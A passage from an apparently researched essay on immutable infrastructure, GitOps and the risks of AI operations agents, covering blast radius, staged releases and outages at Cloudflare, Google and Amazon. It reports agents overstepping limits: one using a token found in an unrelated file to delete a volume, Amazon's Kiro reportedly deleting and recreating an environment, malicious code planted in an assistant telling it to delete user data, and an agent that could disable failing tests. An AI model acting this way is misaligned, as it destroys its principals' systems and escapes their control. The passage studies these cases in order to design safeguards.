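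The rules also need accurate labels. Many tools come with hints about whether they are destructive, but for 118 of 481 tools these hints led to a different class from the draft ratings, partly because the hints have no category for compensable actions. *L3M* classifies each tool by the least reversible thing it can do, so a tool can't be labelled safer than its effects. *POLAR* (2026) looks for a sequence of actions that would undo a call, and blocks the call if the result isn't reversible enough. Neither approach solves the problem that a general tool, such as a command line, can do almost anything.

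PocketOS's agent sent its deletion request with `curl`, a general program for contacting web addresses that agents routinely use for harmless purposes. A rule on the agent's side would have to interrupt every unfamiliar `curl` command or recognise this one as a deletion. Railway can identify the request as a volume deletion whichever program sends it, so a delay or an approval enforced there applies to every agent, including one that has found somebody else's token.

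## How far one mistake can spread

Backups and delayed deletion reduce what people lose permanently, but a mistake can still temporarily take down much of a system. Premise 6 is that a mistake reaches only a limited part of the system. This is somewhat doubtful because immutable infrastructure makes every copy of a component identical, so a bad change can reach all the copies as easily as a good one.

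### The expected loss from one harmful change

The blast radius of an action is the part of a system that it can harm if it is mistaken. To put a cost on it, an operator needs to know what share of the system the mistake hits, how long the system takes to recover, and what nobody can restore. The expected loss from one harmful change is then

*L* = *s*·(*d* + *r*)·*c* + *u*·*V*

where *s* is the share of the system hit, *d* the hours until someone detects the fault, *r* the hours needed to restore service, and *c* the hourly cost of a full outage. The chance of an irrecoverable loss is *u*, and *V* is the value of what would be lost.

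The figures in this example are invented. A company runs 50 identical servers, and a full outage costs it $10,000 an hour. Any harmful change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying data worth $2 million, so *u*·*V* is 0.001 × $2,000,000 = $2,000 throughout.

| Harmful change | *s* | *d* + *r* | Outage cost | Expected data loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server, changed by hand | 0.02 | 5 hours | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
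| The whole declared fleet, then a rollback | 1 | 15 minutes | $2,500 | $2,000 | $4,500 |
| The same change, stopped at the first 5% of the fleet | 0.05 | 15 minutes | $125 | $2,000 | $2,125 |

The rollback is twenty times as fast as the repair by hand, but the outage costs more because the change hit fifty times as many servers. To bring the outage cost down to $1,000, the shop would have to detect the fault and restore the whole fleet within six minutes. Stopping the change at the first two or three servers cuts the outage cost by 95%. After that, nearly all the remaining loss comes from destroyed data. Halving the chance of destroying data would save $1,000, eight times what the shop could save by eliminating the rest of the outage. Staged release and data protection therefore matter more here than immutability alone.

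The table slightly understates the benefit of immutable infrastructure. An agent that can log in to one server can often log in to all 50, and it can run the same command on each with a one-line shell loop. If a mistake repeated on all 50 also took five hours to repair, the outage would cost $50,000, so being able to roll back in fifteen minutes is worth a lot.

The formula also treats harm as proportional to the share of servers hit, which is only roughly true. If one of 50 servers breaks, the other 49 may absorb its work without harm, whereas losing half the servers could overload the rest. And a small *s* doesn't always mean a small data loss. A version that garbles new orders will garble fewer of them if it runs on only 5% of the fleet, but a version that drops the orders table can do so from a single server.

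### Staged release and the changes that bypass it

In a staged release, a pipeline sends a new version to a small part of the fleet and compares its errors and response times with those of the old version. If they look normal, the pipeline moves on to a larger part. Otherwise, it rolls back. The checks will miss some faults. If they missed one harmful change in five, and those changes then reached the whole fleet, the shop's expected outage cost would be 0.8 × $125 + 0.2 × $2,500 = $600, about a quarter of the cost without stages.

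Companies that carefully release software in stages often send out settings all at once. Cloudflare (2025), which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, described two changes it made on 5 December of that year. The first enlarged the memory in which its firewall inspects requests, and engineers released it gradually. They found that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they made a second change to turn the tool off. This looked trivial, since the tool had no effect on customers. But the second change went through a system that updates every server within seconds, and it triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. The failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

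Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 was larger, though no agent was involved. According to Google's report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, Google added a new check on 29 May to Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to its cloud is authorised and within the customer's limits. Google released the code region by region. Part of the code was faulty, but that part ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change. Nobody made such a change during the release, so every stage passed.

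Two weeks later, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the new check everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest regions, recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting programs all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) records 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption to the company's service, which depends on Google Cloud. The outage also took down Google's status page, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began.

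The staged release failed because the fault occurred only when the new code and the new data were combined, and Google had staged only the code. Google has since promised to roll out such data gradually, with time to detect problems.

A repository of configuration files can have the same weakness. If every cluster follows one file, an agent's one-line edit reaches all of them as soon as the reconciling programs next run. A team can avoid this by giving each stage its own file:

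```
clusters/test/shop.yaml       version: 43
clusters/europe/shop.yaml     version: 42
clusters/america/shop.yaml    version: 42
```

The agent has permission to change only the top file. The pipeline copies the new number to the next file only after the checks pass.

By May 2026, Cloudflare had extended staged release to most of its internal configuration changes, with health checks and automatic rollback. It had also begun running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, and it updates the free customers' copy first. One of these services went through its release process more than 50 times in a week, so staged releases can still be frequent.

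Staged rollouts take work to build. Cloudflare requires each team to define how it will measure success, how the release will proceed, and what to do if it fails. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* argues that staging configuration makes little sense for smaller companies because it slows development. That is reasonable for a team that makes a few careful changes a week, but less convincing once an agent makes dozens, since the agent can wait for each stage with little trouble. During an outage, though, waiting prolongs the disruption, so a team has to decide beforehand which repairs may go everywhere at once.

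### One wrong value in a Kubernetes cluster

In *Mutiny! How does Kubernetes fail, and what can we do about it?*, Barletta, Cinque and colleagues (2024) measured how far a single error can spread inside a declarative system. Kubernetes keeps both the desired and the actual state of a cluster in one data store, etcd. The programs around it can crash and restart safely because they read everything they need from the store, but this means they all depend on what it contains.

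The researchers built a cluster of five machines running a small web application and had it carry out routine jobs, such as starting the application, adding copies, and moving copies off a failed machine. In each of 8,782 runs, they tampered with one message on its way into etcd by flipping a single bit, replacing a value with something like zero or empty text, or discarding the message.

| Effect on the cluster | Share of runs |
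|---|---|
| None that the researchers could detect | 67.8% |
| Containers started late or restarted | 1.2% |
| A service had too few or too many resources | 24.2% |
| A service had network faults | 3.6% |
| The cluster could no longer respond properly to changes | 2.8% |
| Outage across the cluster | 0.4% |

Most errors had no effect, often because Kubernetes soon overwrote the wrong value with a correct one. But 282 errors (3.2%) caused the whole system to fail.

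One of the worst failures began when a flipped bit changed a label, the short tag Kubernetes uses to match containers to the object that manages them. The label was for a support program that had to run on every machine. The controller could no longer match the program's containers, so it endlessly started new ones that it couldn't match either. These had priority over ordinary containers, so Kubernetes shut down applications to make room for them. Reconciliation spread the error instead of correcting it. Fields that link objects accounted for 51% of the most serious failures.

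When the researchers repeated the most damaging injections with three copies of the data store, etcd, the results were much the same because all three held the same wrong value. In more than 85% of the experiments, the user who had requested the job got no error message. Kubernetes confirms that it has recorded a new desired state before it tries to reach that state, so an agent can't take a successful reply as evidence that its change worked.

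The 3.2% isn't the chance that an agent's mistake will bring down a cluster, because agents don't flip random bits and the researchers inserted most of their errors after Kubernetes had checked the requests. Those checks would reject some dangerous changes, including one kind of label mismatch that causes endless copying. But they can't catch a value that is valid but wrong, such as port 8000 instead of port 80. In a separate test, wrong values in 12 of the most critical fields got past the checks.

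Barletta and colleagues also studied 81 failures that companies had reported publicly. Misconfigurations caused 33 of them, and 15 of the 81 were cluster-wide outages. At Reddit, a Kubernetes update changed the labels on some machines, and the cluster was down for 314 minutes. Companies tend to publicise their worst failures, so these counts don't show how common such outages are.

The researchers recommend running several smaller clusters instead of a single large one, which limits *s* whatever the cause of the mistake. This requires more machines and more administration. They also suggest limiting how many containers can start and refusing some changes outright, such as reducing the cluster's name service to zero copies.

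### When a missing line means "delete"

Omitting a line from a declarative file can destroy part of a system, whereas forgetting to type a command usually leaves the system as it was. If an agent rewrites a long Terraform file and accidentally drops one resource's block, it has requested that resource's deletion. HashiCorp's *Resource Blocks* describes this as the default behavior, and OpenTofu, an open-source version of Terraform, has the same default.

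The deletion can also extend beyond the missing line. Suppose a shop declares three message queues, which hold jobs that are waiting for a program to process them:

```
variable "names" {
  default = ["orders", "refunds", "emails"]
}

resource "aws_sqs_queue" "jobs" {
  count = length(var.names)
  name  = var.names[count.index]
}
```

An agent removes `"orders"` from the list because the shop has moved its orders elsewhere. Terraform identifies these queues by their position, so queue 0 has to become `refunds` and queue 1 has to become `emails`. AWS can't rename a queue, so Terraform plans to delete all three queues, with any jobs in them, and create two empty ones. Identifying the queues by name, with `for_each` instead of `count`, would limit the deletion to the `orders` queue.

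Some tools have safer defaults. Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* explains that automatic synchronisation doesn't delete resources that are missing from Git unless someone turns on "pruning". Even with pruning on, Argo CD by default won't delete all of an application's resources. However, unwanted resources then remain until someone removes them, which is a form of drift. In Terraform 1.7 and later, a `removed` block can override Terraform's default, so that it stops managing a resource without destroying it.

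A missing value caused an outage at Cloudflare on 20 February 2026, again with no agent involved. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a new cleanup task that was supposed to remove blocks of internet addresses whose owners had asked to withdraw them from the service. The task requested the list with this address:

```
/v1/prefixes?pending_delete
```

The parameter `pending_delete` had no value, so the server ignored it and returned every customer's address blocks. The task began deleting them all. An engineer stopped it 50 minutes later, after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks and customers using them had become unreachable.

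The other three-quarters survived because the task worked through the list gradually. Repairing the damage took much longer than stopping it. Some customers could put their addresses back themselves, but about 300 blocks had also lost their settings on Cloudflare's servers. Engineers finished restoring those settings at 23:03, just over five hours after the withdrawals began. (Tuber and Trumic give the total as six hours and seven minutes, which doesn't match their own timeline.) Cloudflare had written the task to replace risky manual work with something safer, and its test data didn't reveal the fault.

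Cloudflare plans an automatic stop for withdrawals that happen too fast or too broadly. A pipeline could similarly reject any Terraform plan that deletes more than, say, two resources or 5% of the total. This limit would have blocked the deletion of the three queues. It wouldn't block the deletion of a single important database, so plan review and rules about particular kinds of resource are still necessary.

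### Deleting and recreating an environment

Immutable infrastructure depends on replacing components, and the order of the steps matters a lot. Customers may notice nothing if a team starts the new component before removing the old one, but deleting the old one first causes an outage that lasts at least as long as the rebuild. Terraform deletes first by default when it has to replace a resource. The `create_before_destroy` setting reverses the order, but it can't work when, for example, both resources need the same name.

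Automatic replacement caused outages before agents were in use. Barletta and colleagues describe a cluster on Google's Kubernetes service whose machines could no longer report that they were healthy. The automatic scaler deleted and recreated many of them, although they were running their applications correctly.

An agent reportedly made a similar choice at Amazon in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", reportedly causing a 13-hour interruption. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer, and the change didn't need a second person's approval.

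Amazon disputes the report. It attributes the interruption to "misconfigured access controls", not AI, and says any tool or manual action could have caused the same thing. Amazon says the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 AWS regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

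Amazon calls the event brief but gives no duration, and in its published reply it neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment. The exact date is unknown, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives only mid-December. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another Amazon tool, a claim Amazon calls "entirely false".

The two explanations are compatible. Excessive permissions would explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Deleting and recreating a container is often the right repair, and an agent could plausibly do the same to something much larger. It isn't publicly known whether declarative files described this environment. If the 13-hour figure is right, recreating it was slow either way. The damage stayed small because it was confined to one service in one region, so the separation between services and regions probably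 helped more than the ability to rebuild.

Amazon also blamed the reach of a mistake, rather than AI, when its shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. One of them kept shoppers from checking out for six hours (Fortune, 2026). Amazon said that only one of the four involved AI, and that its systems had let a user's error have "broader impact than it should have" (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*). Internal documents had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted that reference before Amazon met to discuss the incidents.

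### What a collection of 188 incidents can show

The largest collection of such cases comes from Cyera, a data security company. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, including news reports, incident databases and online discussions. They sorted the records with Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed the results by hand. They found 344 cases relevant to companies, 188 of which involved direct harm with no outside attacker.

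Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series that accompanied the launch of Agent Guardian, the company's product for controlling agents, so Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject.

Halamish and Tokarev list 65 cases of deleted data or code and 30 of disrupted services. Their main categories add up to 218 cases, not 188, and they don't explain the difference. Some cases have nothing to do with operations agents, such as robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers. They also missed at least one later development. They say PocketOS permanently lost some data, but Railway had recovered it a month before their article.

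The number of cases rose sharply from December 2025, after only 27 between January and November. More people were using agents by then, and journalists were paying more attention to their failures, so the rise doesn't show that agents became more dangerous. The collection is reasonable evidence that agents delete important things fairly often in absolute terms. It is little help in judging premise 6, because the article doesn't compare systems that replace their components with systems that change them in place.

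### Controlling the repository, the pipeline and the state

On servers that people maintain by hand, control depends mainly on who has logins. Under GitOps, a team can remove all of the agent's logins, but anyone who controls the files and programs that build the system can still change all of it.

| Access | What a mistake or an intruder could affect |
|---|---|
| A login to one server | That server, and anything its stored passwords open |
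| Permission to merge into the main branch | Everything the pipeline or the reconciling programs build from it |
| The pipeline's own credentials | Every account in which the pipeline makes changes |
| Permission to write Terraform's state file | The resources it lists, at the next run |
| Direct access to etcd | The whole cluster, without Kubernetes' usual checks |

McLaughlin reports in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* that a hacker uploaded malicious code to Q Developer, another of Amazon's coding assistants. The code instructed the assistant to delete data from customers' computers. The hacker didn't need a login to any of those computers, because the assistant was already running on them.

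Narrow credentials limit how much any one of these routes can reach. Suppose a company runs ten services of equal size through one pipeline, with one credential that can change them all. A mistaken plan could delete all ten. If each service had its own credential and state file, the same mistake could directly affect only one, so *s* would fall from 1 to 0.1. Splitting the state also limits what an accidental `terraform destroy` can delete.

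Separate cloud accounts provide a stronger boundary. The provider refuses a request that uses one account's credentials on another account's resources, unless someone has granted that access. A company can put testing, production and backups in three accounts and give the agent credentials only for testing. In the invented example, if neither the agent nor its pipeline could reach the backups or delete the database, the $2,000 of expected data loss would fall towards zero. With staged release as well, the total could approach $125. Putting only the backups in a separate account would not be enough, because orders placed since the last backup would still be at risk.

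These limits work only if the permissions are what people think they are. The owner of the PocketOS token had created it to manage web domains, but it could also delete a volume, and Amazon's engineer had a broader role than expected. A team can test for this by regularly using the agent's credentials to attempt a forbidden action on a worthless resource. If the action succeeds, the credentials are too broad.

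Separate accounts don't protect against a fault in something they all share. A Google Cloud customer with ten accounts would still have depended on Service Control for all ten on 12 June 2025. A company's own pipeline is also a shared dependency, and its instructions are often in the same repository as the files it checks. An agent that can write to that whole repository could remove a failing test, raise the limit on deletions, or send a change to every cluster at once. The team can keep the pipeline's instructions in a separate repository that the agent can't write to, or require an engineer to approve any change to them.

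## What agents can no longer do

Most of the protections described so far take away something the agent may need during an outage, such as a login, a password or the ability to edit a live file.

### Machines without a shell

Talos Linux is an operating system for machines that run Kubernetes. It has no shell (the program that accepts typed commands), no SSH, no packages and none of the usual Unix tools, according to Sidero Labs' *Philosophy*. The system image is less than 80 MB, and Sidero Labs' *Talos Linux* counts fewer than 50 programs in it. A single file describes each machine, and anyone inspecting or changing the machine must use its API. Many container images also leave out the shell, to give intruders fewer tools.

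An agent can't repair a Talos machine with `sed`, because the machine has no shell. It also can't install a diagnostic tool. Talos 1.13, released on 27 April 2026 (Sidero Labs' *Talos 1.13.0* (2026)), partly remedies this with `talosctl debug`, which starts a temporary container from an image the operator supplies, with access to the machine's processes, network, devices and files.

Sidero Labs' *talosctl debug* gives the example of a firewall rule that silently blocks port 5005. The operator builds an image containing `pwru`, a program that traces network packets through the Linux kernel, and relaxes a kernel restriction that would stop it from working. The trace then shows the firewall dropping the packet. An agent could install the tool on an ordinary server and start at once, but on Talos it needs an image, so a team would benefit from building one before the next outage. For containers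 without a shell, Kubernetes' *KEP-1441* proposed the command `kubectl debug`, which can attach a second container with the missing tools.

Agents also lose the command line, the interface that models are best trained to use. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) compares it with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs to offer models a list of defined operations. Models are trained on millions of shell commands, whereas they have to read an MCP operation's description before using it. But the operation returns structured data, which is easier to interpret than a page of text. An MCP connector also exposes only declared operations, while a command-line tool by default exposes everything it can do.

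A team could therefore replace the shell with a few operations, such as reading a log, listing processes and restarting a service. This works until fixing an outage requires an operation that nobody thought to include.

### The time to fix one fault

On an ordinary server, an agent can edit a script, restart the program and see within seconds whether that fixed the fault. If the script is in a read-only image, the agent has to build and deploy a new image to try the same edit. Developers can avoid some of these rebuilds by having the program reread its settings while it runs, including switches that turn off new features. But they have to build each switch before the outage, and a switch that takes effect everywhere at once can also cause an outage, as Cloudflare found.

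Nobody seems to have timed the same repair by direct command, by configuration change and by new image, so a comparison has to combine separate measurements. Li and colleagues ran six direct Azure operations one after another in 33 seconds, about five and a half seconds each. These operations created networks and similar resources, so changing a port number in Kubernetes is probably faster.

*Performance Evaluation of Intent-Based Networking Scenarios* (Ghosh, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) timed the deployment of a simple nginx application through a repository. The average times to push the files, detect the change and create the application add up to about 4 seconds with Flux and 13 with Argo CD. A third program, Config Sync, took between about one and four minutes, and outside Google Cloud it didn't retain the setting for how often to check the repository. A team that relies on periodic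 checks or reviews its changes would wait longer, because in these tests the repository notified the programs of each change and nobody reviewed it.

Using a new image adds the time needed to build it, test it and start new containers. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) reports that containers took about 60 seconds to recover in services that receive users' requests directly, and about 10 seconds in others. Build times depend too much on the software for an average to be useful.

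| Step | Direct command | Changed configuration file | New image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and test the software | Not needed | Not needed | Usually minutes |
| Review | Usually none | As long as the reviewer takes | As long as the reviewer takes |
| Deliver the change | About 5 seconds | 4 to 13 seconds | 4 to 13 seconds |
| Start new containers | Not needed for a port number | Not needed for a port number | 10 to 60 seconds |

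A declarative repair of the wrong port can therefore take only a few seconds longer than a direct one, not counting the review. Stratus took between two and three and a half minutes to repair each of its wrong-port faults, so the agent's work would take up most of the time with either method. The long delays come from building images and waiting for people.

In *Rebooting Microreboot*'s tests, the agent could use only a restricted set of operations. The program that enforced the restrictions took 0.1 seconds, compared with the 13 seconds the model took to decide on a repair, so automatic checks of this kind hardly slow a repair. For services that don't face users, the agent took 23 seconds and Kubernetes' ordinary automatic restart took 10, so a team that only needs a restart may not need an agent.

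Whether a longer delay is worth accepting depends on how bad the outage is. Suppose the pipeline adds ten minutes to a repair at the invented company that loses $10,000 an hour in a full outage. Those ten minutes would cost about $1,667. If one direct repair in five is harmful, and each harmful one has an expected data loss of $2,000, direct repairs lose an average of $400 in data. Even if the pipeline prevented all of that loss, the direct repair would be cheaper.

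If only one payment in ten is failing, the ten minutes cost about $167, and the pipeline is cheaper. The two options cost the same when the outage affects about a quarter of the service. A bad direct repair can also prolong the outage, which would raise that threshold. The real numbers will differ, but it seems sensible to allow direct repairs when most of a service is down and to require the pipeline for smaller faults.

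Teams can also shorten the pipeline. If the latest version introduced the fault, they can return to the previous image without a build. For a new fix, an on-call engineer can review the change while the build runs.

### Evidence lost with the faulty component

Sidero Labs' advice for a malfunctioning component is to "just cut it out and let a replacement grow". Replacing the component often ends the outage, but it also removes the best evidence of what caused it. When Kubernetes deletes a container, its memory contents, temporary files and open connections are lost. Suppose a payment service fills its memory every six hours. If an agent replaces the container, the errors stop, but nobody can see what filled the memory, and the service fails again six hours later.

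Sending logs and measurements to another machine as the service produces them helps a lot, though it preserves only what someone chose to record. A team can also take the faulty copy out of service and keep it running. Kubernetes runs each copy inside a wrapper known as a pod and finds its pods by their labels, so one command is usually enough:

```
kubectl label pod payments-x7k2 app=quarantine --overwrite
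```

The controller no longer recognises the faulty pod and starts a replacement, and users' requests stop going to the old pod. The agent can then examine the old pod, whose memory is still intact. But that pod still has live passwords and may still take jobs from a queue, so the team should cut off its access to other systems. Strict GitOps would leave the agent without permission for this command, which would be a good candidate for the short list of operations that a restricted agent may use.

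Agents with a shell can also destroy evidence. In one *InfraBench* task, agents had to recover a database whose recent changes were in a separate file, the write-ahead log. Opening the database before copying that file could make the database software discard what the agent needed. Gao and colleagues found this mistake in 13 of the 18 pairings of agent software and model. An operator can guard against it by snapshotting the disk and letting the agent investigate a copy.

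### Four interfaces to the same cloud

The most direct evidence that declarative tools hold agents back comes from *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar et al., 2025). Yang, who also led the work on NSync, and colleagues built four agents to manage virtual machines on Azure. One wrote Python programs, one wrote commands, one wrote Terraform files, and one clicked through Azure's web portal. The table gives each agent's success rate, with average steps in brackets.

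| Interface | Creating machines | Updating them | Monitoring them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python library | 67% (4.5) | 67% (2.0) | 80% (1.25) |
| Command line | 100% (1.6) | 67% (3.0) | 80% (1.0) |
| Terraform | 100% (2.0) | 33% (5.0) | 40% (2.5) |
| Web portal | 33% (46.0) | 67% (20.0) | 100% (2.75) |

Terraform was well suited to creating resources because the agent could write one file and apply it. Updating them requires knowing what already exists, and the whole state file didn't fit in the model's context window. Yang and colleagues expected models with larger context windows to do better.

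The problem with monitoring is more basic, because Terraform records which resources exist and how they are configured but has little information about how they are running. The agent invented code that wasn't Terraform or used outdated methods, and it needed eight steps to find details of a machine's disks, compared with one step on the command line. This is a weak argument against declarative changes, since an agent can use commands to get information and still make all its changes through files.

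The Terraform agent did best on an update that changed a machine from "standard" to "spot", a cheaper type that the provider can reclaim at short notice. Azure can't make this change to an existing machine. The agent edited one setting, and Terraform determined that the change required deleting the machine and creating another. The other agents had to save an image of the old machine, delete the machine and build a new one from the image, but they failed at the first step.

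Saving the image, however, preserves what is on the machine's system disk, and an ordinary Terraform replacement doesn't include that step. If the machine had held data that existed nowhere else, the successful update could have destroyed it, much as the one-line encryption change would have emptied the order database.

The study is small and old. It had three creation tasks, three update tasks and five monitoring tasks. It used an Azure assistant based on GPT-4 and, for the web portal, GPT-4o. All the percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks, so Terraform's shortfall on updates may be due to a single task.

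Newer papers don't settle the question. Li and colleagues (July 2026) didn't repeat the comparison. They point out that every interface ends up sending the same requests to the provider, and argue that what's missing is coordination between agents. In their example, one agent tries to delete a machine permanently while another tries to replace it. The second agent deletes the machine first, so the first agent's request fails. The second agent then creates the replacement, and the first agent retries and deletes it.

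Terraform wouldn't prevent this, because it plans only its own changes. Li and colleagues are building CloudWeaver, a program that checks requests from different agents for conflicts before they reach the provider. When the researchers sent Azure every request that seemed ready, five of six operations succeeded, in 18 seconds. With CloudWeaver, all six succeeded, in 26 seconds.

Current models are much better at both writing Terraform code and repairing systems from a shell, but the tests measured these skills on different tasks. *Incident-Arena* (2026) notes that most live incident tests use demonstration applications and allow general `kubectl` commands or privileged actions, whereas its own 20 tasks use real business applications and restrict the agent's permissions. Running the same tasks with and without a repository would be a good way to measure how much the restrictions reduce a current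 model's performance.

### An agent's own memory

An operations agent is also software, and it often runs in a container that the platform may replace at any time. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems that use LangGraph and run in containers. Of these, 265 needed to keep conversations, paused tasks or other information between requests. A restart, which clears a program's memory but keeps its files, would erase this information in 37.4% of the 265. Replacing the container also discards the files inside it, which would raise the share to 41.5%.

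Most of the systems that lost their memory after a restart had no persistent storage. Others included a database but never connected the agent's memory to it. The researchers then ran 12 of the systems and caused restarts, replacements and other interruptions. Of the 16 failures they had predicted, 14 occurred. One system, SRE-Agent, kept its conversations after a restart but lost them when its container was replaced.

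Restarts can undermine human approval. Of 56 systems that pause for a person's input, 23 would lose the paused task in a restart. An engineer might approve a database change an hour after the agent proposed it, when the agent no longer has any record of the proposal.

Sudden shutdowns can also interrupt an agent's work. LangGraph's production server allows running work 180 seconds to finish, but Docker, a common program for running containers, by default kills a container 10 seconds after sending it a stop signal. Mastouri and colleagues could check this setting in eight deployments, and all eight had kept the ten-second limit. An agent that repairs the cluster it runs on could therefore interrupt itself halfway through a repair.

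The figures come from public projects with at least ten stars on GitHub, and commercial systems may be better built. The usual remedy is to store the agent's memory in a database or on a volume outside its container. *Agyn* (2026) describes a platform that does this with a Terraform configuration, which specifies the agent's instructions, model, passwords and volumes. The platform reattaches the volumes each time it starts the agent. Reviewers can then check changes to the agent as they would changes to a server.

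Some agents also change their own software. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, can install packages it needs for a task. Nous Research's *Nix & NixOS Setup* describes two ways to run it on NixOS. In native mode, Hermes can use only the tools the configuration provides. In container mode, it can install packages freely in a separate Ubuntu container, while its own program comes from the read-only Nix store.

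Packages installed there survive restarts and updates to Hermes, but they disappear when the operator changes the container's base image or its attached folders. Hermes' conversations and memories survive those changes too, because they are stored in a folder on the host. Nous Research suggests building any package the agent relies on into a custom image.

Both modes block commands such as `hermes config set` to keep the live settings in line with the declared ones. But settings that the Nix configuration doesn't mention can still change, and those changes survive a rebuild. The writable container is also a small snowflake server, since nobody may know exactly what Hermes has installed. This is an acceptable compromise for an agent's workspace, which can break without taking the shop down, but it would be a poor way to run the shop's servers.

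### Emergency access

No team can foresee every repair, so most need a way around the pipeline for serious outages. Engineers call this break-glass access. Unless the team controls this access carefully, an agent can use it to bypass every other protection.

An agent inside Talos's debug container could do a lot of damage, because the container can interfere with any process on the machine. Sidero Labs' software removes the container when the user exits, but this doesn't reverse what the user did. In the port 5005 example, the kernel restriction stays relaxed until someone changes the configuration back.

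An on-call engineer should open emergency access, and the agent should hold no emergency password beforehand. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, which it couldn't have done if the token hadn't been created yet. *CAGE-1* (2026) describes an agent that wants to restart a production component. A control system first checks the agent's authority, how much the restart could affect, and the rules on when changes may happen. It sends high-impact actions to a person and records who approved what. *CAGE-1* describes this process as slightly slower but reviewable, but the example is illustrative and doesn't measure the delay.

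The engineer on call may also be asleep or dealing with something else. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate that decides whether to involve a person based on how busy the staff are and how critical the service is. A simpler rule would let an agent restart one service if nobody answers within ten minutes, but never let it act on a database.

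The agent should get a password that covers only the affected service and expires after, say, 30 minutes. Expiry stops new requests, but it doesn't stop a program the agent left running or remove an account it created. If a program reconciles the service with a repository, the team also has to pause that program, or it may undo the repair. The pause needs a time limit too, because if the team forgets to end it, the service can drift from the repository unnoticed.

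The emergency route must not depend on whatever has failed. Talos normally downloads the debug image from a registry, a server that stores images, but an operator can also send the image directly to the machine when the network is the problem.

After an agent changes a live port from 8000 to 80, the repository has to change as well. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) recommends that the model only name the setting and its new value. An ordinary program then changes only that setting in the file, or refuses if it can't do so safely. This suits a port number, but a repair that created a new network needs something more like NSync and a reviewer who can decide whether the network should stay.

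The team can then turn reconciliation back on and replace every container or machine that the agent altered. The replacements contain only what the files declare, so if the fault returns, the files are missing part of the repair. It is better to discover this while the engineers are still at work than during an automatic replacement at the weekend.

Agents can't be relied on to finish this work unprompted. One *InfraBench* task required them to close the incident record after the repair, and they passed 1 of 54 checks for this. A program should therefore keep the incident open until the live system matches the files and the emergency password has expired. The team should also count how often it uses emergency access. If agents need it every week, the pipeline is too slow or lacks an operation they regularly need.

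### When agents should experiment

Garbas wants agents to use quick rollback to take more risks, and warns that "Conservative AI is slow AI". The same reasoning applies to installing software. When `pip` fails to install a Python package, it may already have installed three others, and the agent has to work out which to remove. A failed installation with Nix leaves nothing to clean up, so the agent can immediately try something else.

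Repeated attempts from a clean start seem to help. Gao and colleagues gave every agent three attempts at each task and rebuilt the system before each one. Kimi K2.7 Code achieved a perfect result in 55.6% of its attempts, but it did so at least once on 75% of the tasks. For Claude Fable 5, the best performer, the figures were 77.8% and 83.3%. As with NSync's repeated attempts, an operator would benefit only if they could tell which attempt had succeeded.

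The Nix command `nix develop` opens a shell with the tools for a particular project. The shell mainly changes which programs are available, so a command typed in it can still delete the user's other files or reach a production database. Garbas overstates the protection by writing that mistakes there can't spread beyond the project. An agent that will experiment freely needs a container or virtual machine with no access to those files or the database.

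With that correction, Garbas's view is compatible with most of the restrictions. Immutable infrastructure makes it harder to experiment on the live system but easier to create copies for experiments. Losing live experiments matters most for faults that occur only with real traffic or unusual timing, because a copy may not reproduce them. For those faults, a team can give the agent broad read access or send a small share of real requests to an experimental version.

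Dai and colleagues judge a proposed repair by its blast radius, its reversibility and the agent's uncertainty about it. Similar criteria could help operators decide how much freedom to give an agent on different tasks.

| Task | Suitable freedom | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a failed build | Free experiment in a disposable container | The team can discard every failed attempt |
| Replacing one of many web servers | Action without approval, up to a fixed number of servers | The others can carry the traffic, and the image already exists |
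| Finding out why some payments fail | Wide permission to read, with trial repairs on a copy or a small share of traffic | The fault may depend on real customers |
| Changing database tables, permissions or firewalls | A proposed file change with review | Rollback may not restore lost data or recover leaked data |
| Restoring a service that is completely down | Emergency access to that service | Waiting costs more than most mistakes would |

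An agent's uncertainty can matter more than the kind of task in deciding whether it should act. Dai and colleagues observe that a wrong repair often does more harm than no repair, and their method lets the agent choose to do nothing. An agent that has replaced the same web server three times without success should stop and call someone, even though it has permission to replace the server again.
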